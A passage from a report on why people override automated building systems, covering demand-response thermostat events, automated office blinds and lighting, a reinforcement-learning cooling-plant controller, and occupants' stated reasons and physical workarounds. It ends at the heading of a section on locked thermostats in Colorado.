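Nearly two-thirds of the records in that study also come from one afternoon, 20 August 2019, when 976 homes received the same event. The adjusted share was 32% that day and ranged from 23% to 38% in the other four large events. One hot or mild afternoon can therefore shift the overall figure considerably.

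A thermostat can also reject an event before it starts. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) tested price-based setbacks in 63 California homes and distinguished these rejections from overrides. Thermostats rejected the signal when they were off or in the wrong mode, and one brand could also reject it during a permanent hold. In most of the homes with repeated rejections, residents were using the smart thermostat as a manual one. The utility loses the saving in these homes, but the rejections may not be a response by residents to the event.

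Programme rules also affect the override rate. Utilities routinely remove customers who override often or save little, and Bourg and colleagues suspect that this lowers the reported rates. Suppose 10 of 100 homes override every event and the other 90 override 5% of events. The overall rate is 14.5%, but it falls to 5% if the utility removes the ten, even though nobody is more comfortable. People who dislike outside control are also unlikely to enrol, and those who donate thermostat data are a self-selected subset of those who do enrol.

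Longer events give people more time to become uncomfortable, and Sarran and colleagues found that duration affected the override rate. This doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since an early analysis of the Southern California programme found similar override behaviour in events of all lengths.

### What predicts an override

The clearest predictor of an override is the household's past behavior. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a paper from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, used ecobee records from about 5,000 enrolled US households. It applied fixed-effects regression, which gives each group of observations, such as a place or a month, its own baseline so that lasting differences between groups aren't mistaken for effects of temperature. Earlier overrides were a critical factor in predicting how occupants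 would respond to later events. Indoor and outdoor temperatures, previous exposure to events and housing type also mattered, and semi-detached homes generally had the highest override rates.

Sarran and colleagues used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whichever factor best separates overrides from the rest. Besides event duration, the important factors were how often the occupants usually changed the setpoint, their experience of earlier events and the outdoor temperature. Quick changes in indoor conditions were another possible factor. *Exploring thermostat override behavior* also used ordinary habits and preferences to sort users into "compliant" and "non-compliant" groups before they had experienced any events.

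These results suggest that much of the variation is between households rather than between events, but they don't show which of the four causes is responsible. Semi-detached homes might warm faster, but they might also tend to have different occupants.

The size of the setback should affect overrides, but this is hard to test from the records because utilities tend to choose similar setbacks. The most common increase in Tomat and colleagues' data was 2.2°C (4°F), which is also the limit in Southern California.

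During the first three hours, indoor temperature rose by an average of 0.6°C in the adjusted events and 0.7°C in the others. Tomat and colleagues concluded that warming was not a primary cause of the adjustments. This comparison can't support that conclusion, because overriding restarts the air conditioner, which limits the warming. About two-thirds of the adjusted events also involved a hold that was already in place, so those holds can't have been responses to warming during the event.

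Evaluations for utilities have often claimed that precooling reduces overrides, as it should if people override because they get too hot. Bourg and colleagues tested this by precooling on some days and not on others. Overrides were slightly more common with precooling, and most came during the setback that followed. In interviews, participants reported being more sensitive to the temperature after precooling, which suggests that they noticed the swing from cool to warm. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a controller that counts only degrees above a preferred temperature would miss this kind of discomfort. Some people also object to the precooling itself. Tomat and colleagues recorded 16 manual interruptions during that phase, when the event was unlikely to have made the house too warm.

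Repeated changes can be worse than large ones. In the spring of 2025, Bourg and colleagues sent a new setback each hour to follow electricity prices more closely. Participants received up to seven notices per event, and no device completed all the signals on any test day. The researchers blame notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction. The hourly setbacks were a better match for prices on paper, but they made the experience worse for participants.

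### From events to households

If the same households override every time, an override rate of 12.9% means that about one household in eight objects. If every household instead has a 12.9% chance of overriding each event, independently of what it did before, most households will override at least once over enough events.

The Sacramento programme calls up to 15 events in a summer. Over 15 events, the chance that a household overrides none of them is 0.871^15, or 12.6%, so about 87% of households would override at least once.

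In practice, overrides cluster in fewer homes, as the importance of earlier overrides suggests. If 20 of 100 homes override half of all events and the other 80 override 3.6% of them, the overall rate is still 12.9%. Almost all of the first 20 homes override at least once, but only about 34 of the other 80 do, so about 54 homes override at least once.

At the extremes, the same 12.9% could come from roughly 13 homes overriding every event or from all 100 overriding once or twice. If 13 homes account for nearly every override, the setback probably suits most households, and the designer should find out what is different about the 13. If every home overrides occasionally, most households presumably accept the setback in general but have days when it doesn't suit them, for instance because of illness or guests. An easy override is the right solution for these households, and a smaller setback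 on all 15 days might give up savings without preventing the few overrides that matter.

### What people do afterwards

Overrides also affect the hours after an event. Tomat and colleagues followed 528 events in which occupants overrode the thermostat. In 36% of them, the setting was changed at least once more before the thermostat returned to its schedule. In the rest, the chosen setting stayed in place for an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes.

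The people who waited longer before interrupting an event lowered the setpoint further. Bourg and colleagues similarly found that participants chose a setting about a degree beyond the one they had before the event. Tomat and colleagues connect this to research showing that people who have been too hot enjoy air that is cooler than neutral. If so, the temperature somebody chooses in an override partly compensates for discomfort over the last hour, and a controller shouldn't treat it as their preference for the next day.

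To estimate the effect on demand, the researchers simulated settings from real homes in the same one-storey Ontario house. The event ran from 3 to 6 p.m. The figures below are for the cooling the house needed, so the electricity used would be lower.

| Case | Average, 3–6 p.m. | Average, 6 p.m.–midnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 2.12 kW | 1.73 kW | 17.05 kWh |
| Event without an override | 0.68 kW | 1.81 kW | 13.24 kWh |
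| Hold already in force before the event | 0.93 kW | 1.75 kW | 13.63 kWh |
| Override at 5:30 p.m. | 1.09 kW | 2.16 kW | 16.59 kWh |
| Override at 4 p.m., to 5°C below the event setting | 2.80 kW | 2.07 kW | 21.21 kWh |

In the last case, the house needed 32% more cooling at peak than it would have without an event. The override at 5:30 p.m. removed most of the energy saving but still left peak demand at about half its usual level, so the utility got much of what it wanted. The hold made little difference, which is another reason to count holds and interruptions separately. Each row represents one household's settings, so the table illustrates the range of outcomes but not how common they are.

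### What overrides cost the grid

Sarran and colleagues found that overrides cut the expected demand reduction by a percentage of the same order as the override rate. Research on 403 ecobee thermostats in Southern California Edison's 2019 programme found a much greater loss. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022), an early abstract, reported that about 15% of participants overrode each event and that these overrides halved the savings in cooling load.

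A small share of homes can have such a large effect because an overriding home uses more power than normal while it cools down again. If 100 homes each use 0.4 kilowatts less than usual in the third hour of an event, they save 40 kilowatts. If 15 of them instead override and run their air conditioners continuously, each using 1.5 kilowatts more than usual, those 15 add 22.5 kilowatts while the other 85 save 34. The net saving is then 11.5 kilowatts, 71% less than if nobody had overridden.

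Savings are also worth more at some hours than at others. Effective load carrying capability measures how much a resource contributes when the grid might run short. Planners simulate the grid under many combinations of weather, demand and power-station failures, and calculate the risk of a shortage. They add the resource, which lowers the risk, and then add demand until the risk returns to its original level. The extra demand the grid can serve is the resource's effective load carrying capability, usually expressed as a percentage of its nominal capacity. If a 100-megawatt programme has a capability of 34%, the grid can serve 34 megawatts more demand at the same risk.

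The early abstract reported that overrides reduced this score from 34% to 25%. The published paper, *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023), reports that overrides can reduce reliability value by 60%.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a fall from 34% to 25% is nine percentage points but 26% of the original value. The rest seems to come mainly from what the researchers modelled. The early figure describes the programme as it ran in 2019, while the published paper compares alternative designs for California. Overrides had little effect on programmes with one-hour events, and the 60% loss applies to programmes with events of three or four hours. Scale may also matter. An intermediate version, *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* by Wildstein, Craig and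 Vaishnav, reports a loss of 10% for the 403 homes and 25% when the results are extended to California's single-family housing. "Can halve" is therefore fair for long events, but overrides don't typically cause a loss that large.

Long events do badly because the savings shrink while the number of homes cooling down again grows. In the intermediate version, overrides left total load higher after 160 minutes than if no thermostats had enrolled. A four-hour event would then increase load for its last 80 minutes.

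Meter readings from two other programmes that allowed overrides are more encouraging. In the Hydro One trial, enrolled homes still used 19% less electricity in the fourth hour of the longer events. In Sacramento's ordinary four-hour events in 2024, the average saving was 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour and still 0.34 in the worst. The Southern California result relies on modelled cooling loads for 403 thermostats, and it may reflect that region's weather or the model's assumptions about how hard air conditioners work after an override.

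A saving that shrinks during an event can count for little under the rules, even if it stays positive. Sacramento's utility can count the programme towards its required reserves only if the saving lasts four hours, and only the lowest hour counts. The utility tried starting the setback at different times in different homes, which raised the lowest hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kilowatts per home but cut the average from 0.70 to 0.54. Liddell and colleagues point out that the requirement for a flat saving comes from accounting rules and planning software, not from the grid itself.

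### Lost capacity or a condition of enrolment

A grid planner sees an override as lost capacity and naturally wants to discourage it with prices, shorter events or the removal of frequent overriders. There is also a moral case for discouraging overrides, because a person who overrides during a real shortage puts others at risk after accepting money to help.

The other view is that people enrol because they can override. Tomat and colleagues report that most programmes allow overrides and that this option makes people much more willing to join. One of their sources is *Promoting acceptance of direct load control programs in the United States*, in which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked US residents about air-conditioner control with and without payment or an override option. What people say they would accept is weaker evidence than actual enrolment. Still, Southern California Edison tells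 customers that overriding a few events instead of leaving the programme is a "win-win solution for all".

If overrides reduce a programme's value from 34 to 25, a version without overrides is worth more only if it keeps at least 74% of the enrolment (25/34). If overrides remove 60% of the value, the version without them needs to keep just over 40%. With one-hour events, where overrides remove almost none of the value, losing even a few percent of customers would cancel the gain. The case for restricting overrides is therefore strongest for long events, which are also the most likely to make occupants miserable.

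This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the stricter programme, because the customers who leave first are likely to be those who override most, and those who remain would have contributed most of the savings anyway. It also ignores comfort and health. A utility that blocked overrides would need another way to learn that a resident was ill. Southern California Edison excludes customers who receive a medical allowance for air conditioning, which accounts for one known need in advance but does not help someone who develops a fever in August.

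Shorter events seem like the better first step, since they reduce the savings lost to overrides while still letting occupants override. They don't suit every shortage. A utility that needs four hours of relief would have to run events in different homes in turn, and average savings would be lower, as Sacramento found.

Removing customers who override every event in the first hour is also defensible, because they collect the credit and contribute almost nothing. The rule seems to assume a conflict of interest, but people in a top-floor flat that becomes unbearably hot within half an hour would have the same record and lose the credit too. Southern California Edison also removes customers whose electricity use never reaches 1.5 kilowatt-hours in the hour before or after an event, on the grounds that such homes have shown no reduction. A household that leaves its air conditioner off all summer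 could fail that test without ever overriding an event.

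## Automated blinds, lights and cooling in workplaces

Residents who override a thermostat usually want a different temperature, which is what the thermostat controls. An automated office blind affects heat, glare, daylight, the view out and the view in, but the rule that moves it often depends on only one or two readings of sunlight. A worker who raises a blind that the system has just lowered may want something the rule doesn't account for, such as the view out, and changing the rule's threshold would not fix that.

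### What the blind rule leaves out

*Lightswitch-2002* (Reinhart, 2004) describes a simulation model of lights and blinds in small offices that includes the usual rule for automated blinds. The system lowers the blinds fully as soon as direct sunlight of more than 50 watts per square metre reaches the desk. It tilts the slats to the smallest of three angles that blocks the sun, and opens the blinds fully the rest of the time.

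Real systems use various thresholds. *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) examines an open-plan office in northern Italy where the system closed the blinds' slats when the sun was in the occupants' field of view and solar radiation exceeded 250 watts per square metre. When the sun moved on, the system returned the slats to horizontal but left the blinds down, partly to make them last longer.

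Both rules use sunlight as a proxy for discomfort. Reinhart lists several things missing from the model, including privacy, overheating and the direction a person faces. Workers in a dense city may close their blinds on a sunless day to stop people opposite from looking in. Someone who sits with their back to the window may have sun on the desk but no glare in their eyes, though it may reflect off their screen. The rule also gives no value to the view, so it treats an hour behind closed blinds as no loss if they kept the sun out.

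Some overrides correct a faulty measurement. Derbas (2024), in *Optimizing Automated Shading Systems in Office Buildings by Exploring Occupant Behaviour*, tested two commercial blind controllers and found that their accuracy was limited, possibly because of cost or the position and angle of their sensors. If a roof sensor detects bright sun while a neighbouring building shades the window, a worker who raises the blind may still fully agree that blinds should come down in bright sun.

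### The 88% figure

The best-known evidence on blinds comes from ten German offices, each with one or two occupants. In *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, Reinhart and Voss (2003) recorded how occupants used external blinds that moved automatically but could be overridden, from March to December 2000. The occupants accepted automatic opening more readily than automatic closing. They raised the blinds again after 88% of automatic lowerings, according to *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019). The original study's abstract reports the difference but not the percentage.

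These people most likely resisted the automatic lowering because it often happened when the sun wasn't bothering anyone, so it took away daylight and the view without any benefit. All of them used their blinds to keep out direct sunlight above 50 watts per square metre, so they didn't object to lowered blinds as such. If they had rejected automation in general, they would have resisted the automatic raising too.

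The 88% covers only automatic lowerings, but other researchers sometimes quote it as if it covered all automatic movements. Luna-Navarro and colleagues, for example, write of "occupant overrides as high as 88 %" without mentioning lowerings. If a system lowers the blinds 100 times and raises them 100 times, and occupants reverse 88 of the lowerings and 10 of the raisings, the override rate is 88% for lowerings but 49% for all automatic movements. Both figures are shares of movements, not of people or days, and with only ten offices, a few determined occupants could account for much of the total.

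### Switching the automation off

A larger study, *Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve et al., 2014), followed 40 Dutch offices with motorised external blinds for five months. Many office workers stopped overriding individual movements and turned the automatic mode off, and in a majority of the offices it was permanently off. The study recorded 3,433 blind adjustments, or 0.86 per office per day. Users made 73.6% of these, and the automatic system made the rest.

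The 73.6% is therefore not an override rate, because the users' share includes every adjustment made in offices where the automatic mode was off and there was nothing to overrule. Counting reversals only in the offices that kept the mode on would understate objections to the automation, because it would leave out the people who had turned it off. The same thing happens when utilities remove frequent overriders from their programmes. Turning the mode off, like setting a permanent hold on a thermostat, is a strong sign of dissatisfaction at the time, but afterwards the designer gets no more evidence about which movements the person would have rejected.

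The correlation between hours of sunshine and manual lowering of the blinds was 0.354, so in a simple linear model, sunshine would account for only about an eighth of the variation. People who used manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than people who kept the automatic mode. The automation may have helped those who kept it, but it's equally possible that people in the sunniest or most awkward offices were both less comfortable and more likely to switch it off.

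Some corrections may reflect surprise more than disagreement with the objective. *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* reports two experiments with a virtual window, in which an added interface signalled what the blinds were doing and were about to do. Users were more satisfied than with the original system and made fewer corrections after automatic movements. This suggests that people reverse some movements because they don't understand them. It could also mean that people accept movements that are signalled in advance, even when they would rather have the view. The experiments can't separate these explanations very well, because participants at a virtual window weren't exposed to real sun.

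### Too dim in Oakland, too bright in Trondheim

Designers can include the view in the objective and still give it almost no weight. In *Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System*, Vine, Lee and colleagues (1998) tested a controller that ranked its goals in a federal building in Oakland, California. It blocked direct sun at all times. Within that limit, it adjusted the slats to admit 540–700 lux of daylight (lux measures the light falling on a surface) and used electric light to make up any shortfall below 510 lux. It set the slats to horizontal, so that people could see out, only when there was no direct sun and not too much daylight. On sunny July mornings, the two higher priorities completely overrode the view setting.

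Fourteen office workers each spent three hours in the room, one under each of three kinds of control, in random order. In automatic mode, the controller ran the blinds and lights, and the researchers didn't ask the workers to adjust anything. In a second mode, the workers could adjust the controller's settings, such as the light level and how often the blinds moved. In manual mode, they worked the blinds and lights themselves. Eight workers found the lighting comfortable in automatic mode, compared with 12 in manual mode. Ten wanted more daylight in automatic mode, compared with four in manual mode.

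The light levels are some evidence that the target was too low, although part of the difference between modes comes from the experiment's design. In the morning, the average was 598 lux in automatic mode and 1,493 lux in manual mode, and in the afternoon it was 588 and 1,030 lux. The manual hour began with the electric lights on, and they could only be on or off, so anyone who left them alone got about 580 lux from them. In the afternoon, people let in about as much daylight as the controller had, and the extra light came entirely from the lamps. The morning figures are better evidence of a preference, because people let in about 1,080 lux of daylight, twice as much as the controller did.

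A designer could deal with most of this by raising the lower light limit, which Vine and colleagues suggested moving from 510 to about 560 lux. But two volunteers wanted things that a light target doesn't represent. One wanted more light to stay alert, not to see better. Another, who was used to a warm office, tried to let in more sun because the room was cold, but the controller was partly designed to keep out solar heat.

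The controller's settings weren't a reliable guide to what people wanted either. Eight people said they wanted more light while they had a slider that would have provided it. One of them had set the slider to 272 lux, close to the minimum, but received 663 lux because the sun was bright, and was moderately comfortable. The researchers suspected that people hadn't understood the slider. A system that learned from the 272 lux setting would have made the room darker for someone who said they wanted more light.

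The error went the other way in Trondheim, Norway, where Lolli and colleagues had 11 people work in two identical test offices. One office had automated blinds and ceiling lights, and in the other the occupants controlled both. The automated blind was first set to close when the desk received 2,000 lux. The closed blind let through only about 5% of the light, so on partly cloudy days the desk got less than 600 lux and the ceiling lights came on. To save electricity, the researchers raised the limit to 3,000 lux and accepted that this might increase glare.

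Occupants rated the light "just right" 67% of the time in the automated office and 81% in the manual one. They rated it slightly too bright 22% of the time in the automated office, compared with 3% in the manual one. The light level averaged 1,578 lux under automatic control and 1,120 lux where people chose for themselves. The Oakland designers had let in less morning sun than people wanted, while the Trondheim designers let in more. Since people in the automated office couldn't override the blinds, a log of overrides would have shown no dissatisfaction.

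### When people override a system that helps them

Frequent overrides don't prove that people would be better off without automation. Over two months in autumn 2020, Luna-Navarro and colleagues switched the Italian office back and forth between automatic control with overrides and fully manual control. Eleven of the office's 14 occupants rated their comfort and pressed a button whenever something bothered them.

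According to a table in *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façades* (de la Barra Luegmayer, 2026), a review and set of experiments from Delft, occupants adjusted the blinds because of glare 7 times under automatic control and 18 times under manual control. Desks near the window spent 73 hours above 27°C during the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the two automatic periods. Outdoor conditions were similar in the first automatic period and the manual one, so the weather probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The automatic system closed the slats before the sun became a nuisance, while people tended to wait until they were already hot or dazzled.

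Overall satisfaction and satisfaction with personal control were both higher with the automation, even though the system made many of the decisions. But people also complained more often about losing daylight and the view. As in the German offices, they were happier when the system opened the blinds than when it closed them. The rule did well at reducing heat and glare, as it was designed to, but did badly on the view, which it restored only when neither heat nor glare was a threat.

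About 30% of the complaints about daylight and view came when the blinds were already open. The sky was overcast or the person sat far from the window, so no blind rule could have fixed these complaints. A designer who treated every complaint about daylight or view as evidence against the threshold would have set the blinds to open more often and brought back the glare.

The system resumed automatic control 30 minutes after an override. This helps when the person only wanted to look out for a while, but it can turn one lasting preference into many overrides. Somebody who wanted the view from noon to 4 p.m. on a sunny day might have to override the system eight times. In one of the Dutch offices, the same person could switch off the automatic mode once and never register another override.

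A smaller experiment in Cambridge, England, had a less favourable result. In *The influence of occupant behaviour on the energy performance* (Luna-Navarro, Gaetani and colleagues, 2022), eight volunteers each spent one day in a test office with manual blinds and one with automated blinds they could override. They knew that the automation was meant to save energy. They adjusted the blinds 25 times on the automated days and 13 times on the manual days, with the overrides split evenly between raising and lowering. A model that assumed no overrides predicted that heating, cooling and ventilation would use 4.84 kilowatt-hours a day with the automated blinds. Measured use was 5.33 kilowatt-hours, about 10% more than predicted and also more than on the manual days.

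With eight people, differences in weather or in a couple of individuals could produce a gap of that size. The wider literature is divided too. De la Barra Luegmayer found 91 studies of automated façades, of which only 25 involved human participants. Their comparisons of occupants' responses included 21 where automation made things worse, 21 where it made them better and 18 where it had no effect.

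Some designs reduce overrides by giving people more ways to get what they want. Derbas studied an office building in Luxembourg where windows had both internal and external shades, and occupants overrode the automated system relatively rarely. A person can block glare with one shade and leave the other open. Derbas's experiments also favoured a blind that stops partway, which can shade the desk while leaving part of the window clear. De la Barra Luegmayer notes that slow, quiet movement can also reduce overrides. It makes the change less disruptive but doesn't bring the system's objective any closer to what people want.

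### One set of blinds for everyone

Most of these studies used rooms with one or two people. In a shared office, an override that makes one person comfortable can make a colleague uncomfortable. The layout of the Italian office made this likely, because opening the slats for people at the back let the sun in on people at the front. Those 2.5 metres from the glass got the most heat and glare, while those 8.5 to 10 metres away complained most about the lack of daylight and view. The people at the back also felt they had little control over the blinds, although there were touchscreen controls near the desks.

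Suppose closing the slats spares three people by the window 4 units of discomfort each but adds 1 unit for each of eight people further back. A controller that minimises total discomfort closes the slats, because this prevents 12 units and adds only 8. A controller that treats each override as a vote opens them, because eight people outnumber three. A designer might also decide that nobody should have to work with the sun in their eyes, and make glare a comfort constraint that closes the slats whatever the other eight prefer. Better sensors can't settle which of these approaches is right, because they differ in how they weigh one person's comfort against another's.

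The override log doesn't reliably show what everyone in a shared office wants either. Reinhart cites evidence that people are less likely to interrupt their work to use a switch by the door than one within reach of the desk, so the log overrepresents those who sit closest to the controls. It also underrepresents people who dislike arguments. If someone opens the slats at 2 p.m. and nobody closes them, the others may have agreed, or they may have decided not to quarrel with a colleague.

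Separate controls for each section of the façade, which Luna-Navarro and colleagues recommend for large glazed areas, reduce the conflict but can't eliminate it. In the Italian office, low winter sun reached desks deep inside the room, so light through one person's open section could still dazzle somebody several metres away.

### Lights that switch themselves off

An automatic lighting system may have the right objective, but people may change their habits in response to the system. An occupancy sensor switches the lights off after detecting nobody for a set time. An engineer might estimate the saving from how often people currently leave the lights on, but *Users' experiences of lighting controls* (van Someren, Beaman and Shao, 2018) cites earlier research showing that these habits can change once the sensor is installed. People who used to switch off the lights as they left come to rely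 on the sensor, which acts only after a delay, so electricity use can go up.

Suppose a sensor switches the lights off 15 minutes after everyone has left. A worker who leaves the office four times a day and always used to switch the lights off by hand now relies on the sensor, so they stay on for an extra hour a day. For a colleague who used to forget the lights one night in ten, for 14 hours at a time, the sensor saves about 1.4 hours a day on average. The sensor therefore saves a little energy in an office with one of each, but wastes energy if there are two careful people for every forgetful one. A shorter delay would waste less but would more often switch the lights off while people are sitting still.

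Dimming can have a similar effect. Some systems dim the electric lights as daylight increases, so that the total light stays about the same. Reinhart simulated one in a south-facing office in Toronto and found that it could save between nothing and 60% of lighting energy, depending on how reliably people switched off the lights. In the simulation, someone who opened the blinds every morning could use more electricity than someone who kept them closed all year. On a bright afternoon, the lights are so dim that the person with open blinds doesn't notice they're on, goes home and leaves them to brighten after dark.

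Nobody is there to override a lamp left on in an empty room, so this waste doesn't appear in the override log. People would override the controls if the lights went out while they were still working, or if the dimming became annoying, as it did for three of the 14 people in Oakland's automatic mode. A designer who relied on overrides alone would keep lengthening the delay, because no override would show that it was too long.

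### Operators and cooling plants

In a large building, an operator is often better placed than an office worker to override the cooling. Chillers in a central plant cool water, pumps send it around the building, and controllers follow a written sequence of operations that specifies which machines to run and at what settings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at two sites. The learning system cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus plant and a mixed-use commercial building, and stresses that these were two field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

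The software recommended setpoints for the existing controllers to follow, aiming to minimize energy use within limits on comfort and safety. According to the survey, it first ruled out unsafe actions, then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, except when it occasionally explored to learn more. If no safe action remained, it returned control to the ordinary sequence of operations.

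The list of limits therefore has to be thorough, because the software can use any saving that the list doesn't forbid. Luo and colleagues name constraint satisfaction as one of the main challenges of the live experiments. It is difficult partly because experienced operators follow rules they may never have written down. Suppose they alternate between two chillers so that both wear evenly. An optimiser that minimises energy would run the more efficient one all summer while keeping every office at the right temperature. The missing rule might first become apparent when an operator switched to the other chiller by hand.

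That override would expose a real omission, but other overrides may not. An operator who gets angry calls about warm offices, but no credit for a lower electricity bill, has a reason to keep the water colder than the building needs. Another may override a setting during a repair and forget to release it, as residents do with thermostat holds. To tell these cases apart, the building's owner would need to record a reason for each manual change. The owner would also need to log separately when the software hands control to the old sequence, since nobody has overridden it in that case.

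A cooling plant's log may not reflect office workers' discomfort at all. Workers can't change the temperature of the chilled water, and if their wall thermostats have no effect either, the log will contain only the operator's choices.

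## What occupants say, and what they do when they cannot override

Researchers usually have to ask people why they changed a setting. The answers are most reliable soon after the change, because people remember intense or unusual episodes better than ordinary ones and tend to rearrange their memories to fit a story. Someone interviewed in October about July may remember one unbearable evening and forget thirty small adjustments.

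### Asking at the time

Momentary assessment reduces this problem by asking people a few short questions during their daily lives, close to the event. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) used it in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts for *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*. They sent surveys to every adult's phone. Some surveys followed a thermostat change, others arrived at random times while the person was at home, and people could also complete one whenever they liked.

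Each survey was meant to take less than ten seconds. It asked whether people wanted to be warmer or cooler, how strongly, and whether in the past hour they had done anything else that affects how warm they feel, such as changing clothes, opening a window or turning on a fan. Finally, it asked them to give the reason in their own words. The random surveys provided a comparison because they covered times when people had left the thermostat alone.

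The researchers analysed 528 surveys from autumn 2023, of which 220 included a reason. They labelled the reasons without seeing the other answers, and could give one reason several labels. In 118 of the 220 (54%), the person was reacting to feeling too hot or too cold. Outdoor conditions came up in 36, other people in 19, routines in 18, practical tasks in 17 and money in only one.

Pathak and colleagues conclude that non-thermal factors at least partly motivated almost half of the responses. This is probably an overestimate, because their main thermal label covers only the respondent's own discomfort at that moment. Someone who closes the blinds to keep out the afternoon heat gets a different label, and so does someone who adjusts the thermostat because their wife is cold. Many of the other 102 reasons may therefore still be about temperature, but at a later hour or for another person. A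 controller that perfectly modeled one person's present comfort would still not account for these reasons.

The 54% covers reasons for any action people reported, including opening a window, so it is not a share of overrides either. Another 308 surveys included no reason. People may also be more willing to type "too cold" than to describe an argument with their spouse.

The single mention of money is weak evidence that people don't care about cost. The study included no demand-response events, and heating and cooling bills are usually modest in early autumn. Someone worried about the bill may also leave the thermostat alone, so no survey is triggered. The researchers sent no surveys between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so they missed people who woke up hot. They also sent none within 15 minutes of someone arriving home, when many of the Ontario overrides seem to have happened.

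The surveys record actions that a thermostat log leaves out. Among people who gave discomfort as their reason after a thermostat change, there were 29 reports of changing clothes in the previous hour, 24 of changing activity and 17 of using a fan. In the random surveys, the corresponding counts among people who gave discomfort as their reason were 25, 7 and 6.

It is unclear whether people generally use these remedies alongside the thermostat or instead of it. The paper's abstract reports that changes of clothes and activity were less common around thermostat changes, but its results section reports that they were more common. Both report that fan use was more common.

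### Sorting the reasons

The researchers' labels don't correspond to the four causes of an override, but individual answers often suggest one. A person who gave "waking up" as the reason probably has a missing preference, a regular wish that the schedule doesn't include. The person who wanted to hear a video call also had a missing preference if they had to silence a noisy fan, because a temperature target doesn't account for noise. Someone who had come in hot from a walk had a changed preference, which would probably pass within the hour.

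The 19 answers that involved other people are some of the only direct evidence of conflict within households, which is almost impossible to see in thermostat records. One person wrote that others in the household would complain. If that worry stops someone from touching the thermostat, the records show no override despite the conflict. Fewer answers mentioned mistakes, but one respondent admitted to not having set something right.

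When asked why they overrode a thermostat, occupants most often give answers like "Too hot in here", which are the least helpful for specifying objectives. The scheduled temperature may always be too warm for this person, they may have just exercised, or they may be rejecting somebody else's setting. Asking what was different from the day before would help a designer more than asking another question about temperature.

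For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people about living with an early version of the Nest, which built its schedule from residents' manual changes. Ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks. People liked the device overall but found its learning less useful than they had expected. The software could not detect the intent behind a change, so it could treat one meant for a single evening as a lasting preference. Users also had trouble understanding how the device worked. Some found workarounds, while others gave up on the learning features.

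The interviewees were early users, and Nest's software has since changed, so the interviews are a poor guide to current Nest thermostats. The difficulty they describe is more general, because one button press doesn't show how long the person wants the change to last. Yang and Newman suggested letting users mark a change as an exception.

### Mistaken beliefs about thermostats

Some householders in an older set of interviews also believed that a more extreme setpoint works faster. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton called this the valve theory, because people who hold it treat the thermostat like a car's accelerator. Other householders held the feedback theory, in which the thermostat switches the heating on and off around the setpoint.

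Suppose a house is at 80°F and its air conditioner can cool it by 3°F an hour. With a setpoint of 74°F, the house reaches 74°F after two hours and the air conditioner stops. With a setpoint of 68°F, the house also reaches 74°F after two hours, but the air conditioner keeps running for another two hours unless somebody intervenes.

A very low setpoint isn't always a mistake, however. If the thermostat is in a cool hallway, a resident may have to set it to 68°F to bring a sunny bedroom down to 74°F. Some variable-speed air conditioners do run harder when the room temperature is further from the setpoint. To identify a mistaken belief, a researcher has to know the equipment and the house as well as what the resident thinks.

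*A review of select human-building interfaces and their relationship to human behavior* (Day, McIlvennie and colleagues, 2020) gives the delay between a thermostat change and its effect as one reason people find thermostats hard to understand. Anyone can learn what a light switch does by trying it, because it works at once, but after changing a thermostat a person may feel nothing for half an hour and conclude that the change was too small or that the device is broken. The review also notes that people in overheated buildings may open windows in winter instead of turning the heating down, and that building users rarely get any training or instructions.

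*High-efficiency building bloopers revealed through occupant studies* (2017), a press release on research by Julia Day of Washington State University, describes a building with signals for the best times to open and close the windows. None of the occupants knew what the signals meant, so their failure to follow the advice didn't show that they disagreed with it.

### Tape, ice lollies and a toy bird

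People who understand a system well may still have no way to override it. At a remote weather station that Day studied, automatic lights hindered the employees' work at night. The staff had to sit still for about 15 minutes before the lights went out. Once, a sneeze turned them back on and everyone had to start again.

The lighting rule assumed that people in a room want light, which is true almost everywhere but was wrong here. The rule omitted a preference, and an ordinary off switch would have solved the problem. The same is true of another of Day's cases, in which a worker taped over a motion sensor because the lights caused headaches.

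A third worker wanted the lights on, but the motion sensor was around a corner and kept switching them off because it could not detect anyone. The worker put a toy drinking bird, which rocks back and forth, where the sensor could detect it. The worker agreed with the objective of lighting occupied rooms, but the sensor was failing to measure occupancy. The bird kept triggering the sensor after the worker had gone home, so this fix could waste more energy than an override that expired.

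None of these workarounds is strictly an override, because the workers changed what the sensor detected rather than a setting. With the tape on, the system registers an empty room and keeps it dark, while the bird makes an empty office look occupied all night. An engineer checking either log would see the system following its rule.

Day also saw people put ice lollies on thermostats to start the heating, and one person who had taped a coin to a windowsill to reflect light onto a thermostat and start the air conditioning. If an optimiser used the thermostat's readings to learn how quickly a room warms up, an ice lolly on the sensor would keep the reading low while the heating ran, and the software would greatly overestimate how long the room takes to heat. It might then turn the heating on hours too early the next day. A workaround can therefore damage the data more than a blocked override,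 which only leaves a gap.

These cases are memorable partly because they are odd, and the press release doesn't give the number of people who used the same kinds of controls without tape or toys, so a designer can't tell from them how common workarounds are. They do show that measurements can mislead without an explanation. Day found that occupants often looked simply wasteful in the quantitative data, and that interviews and open-ended survey answers explained their behavior.

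### Locked thermostats in Colorado

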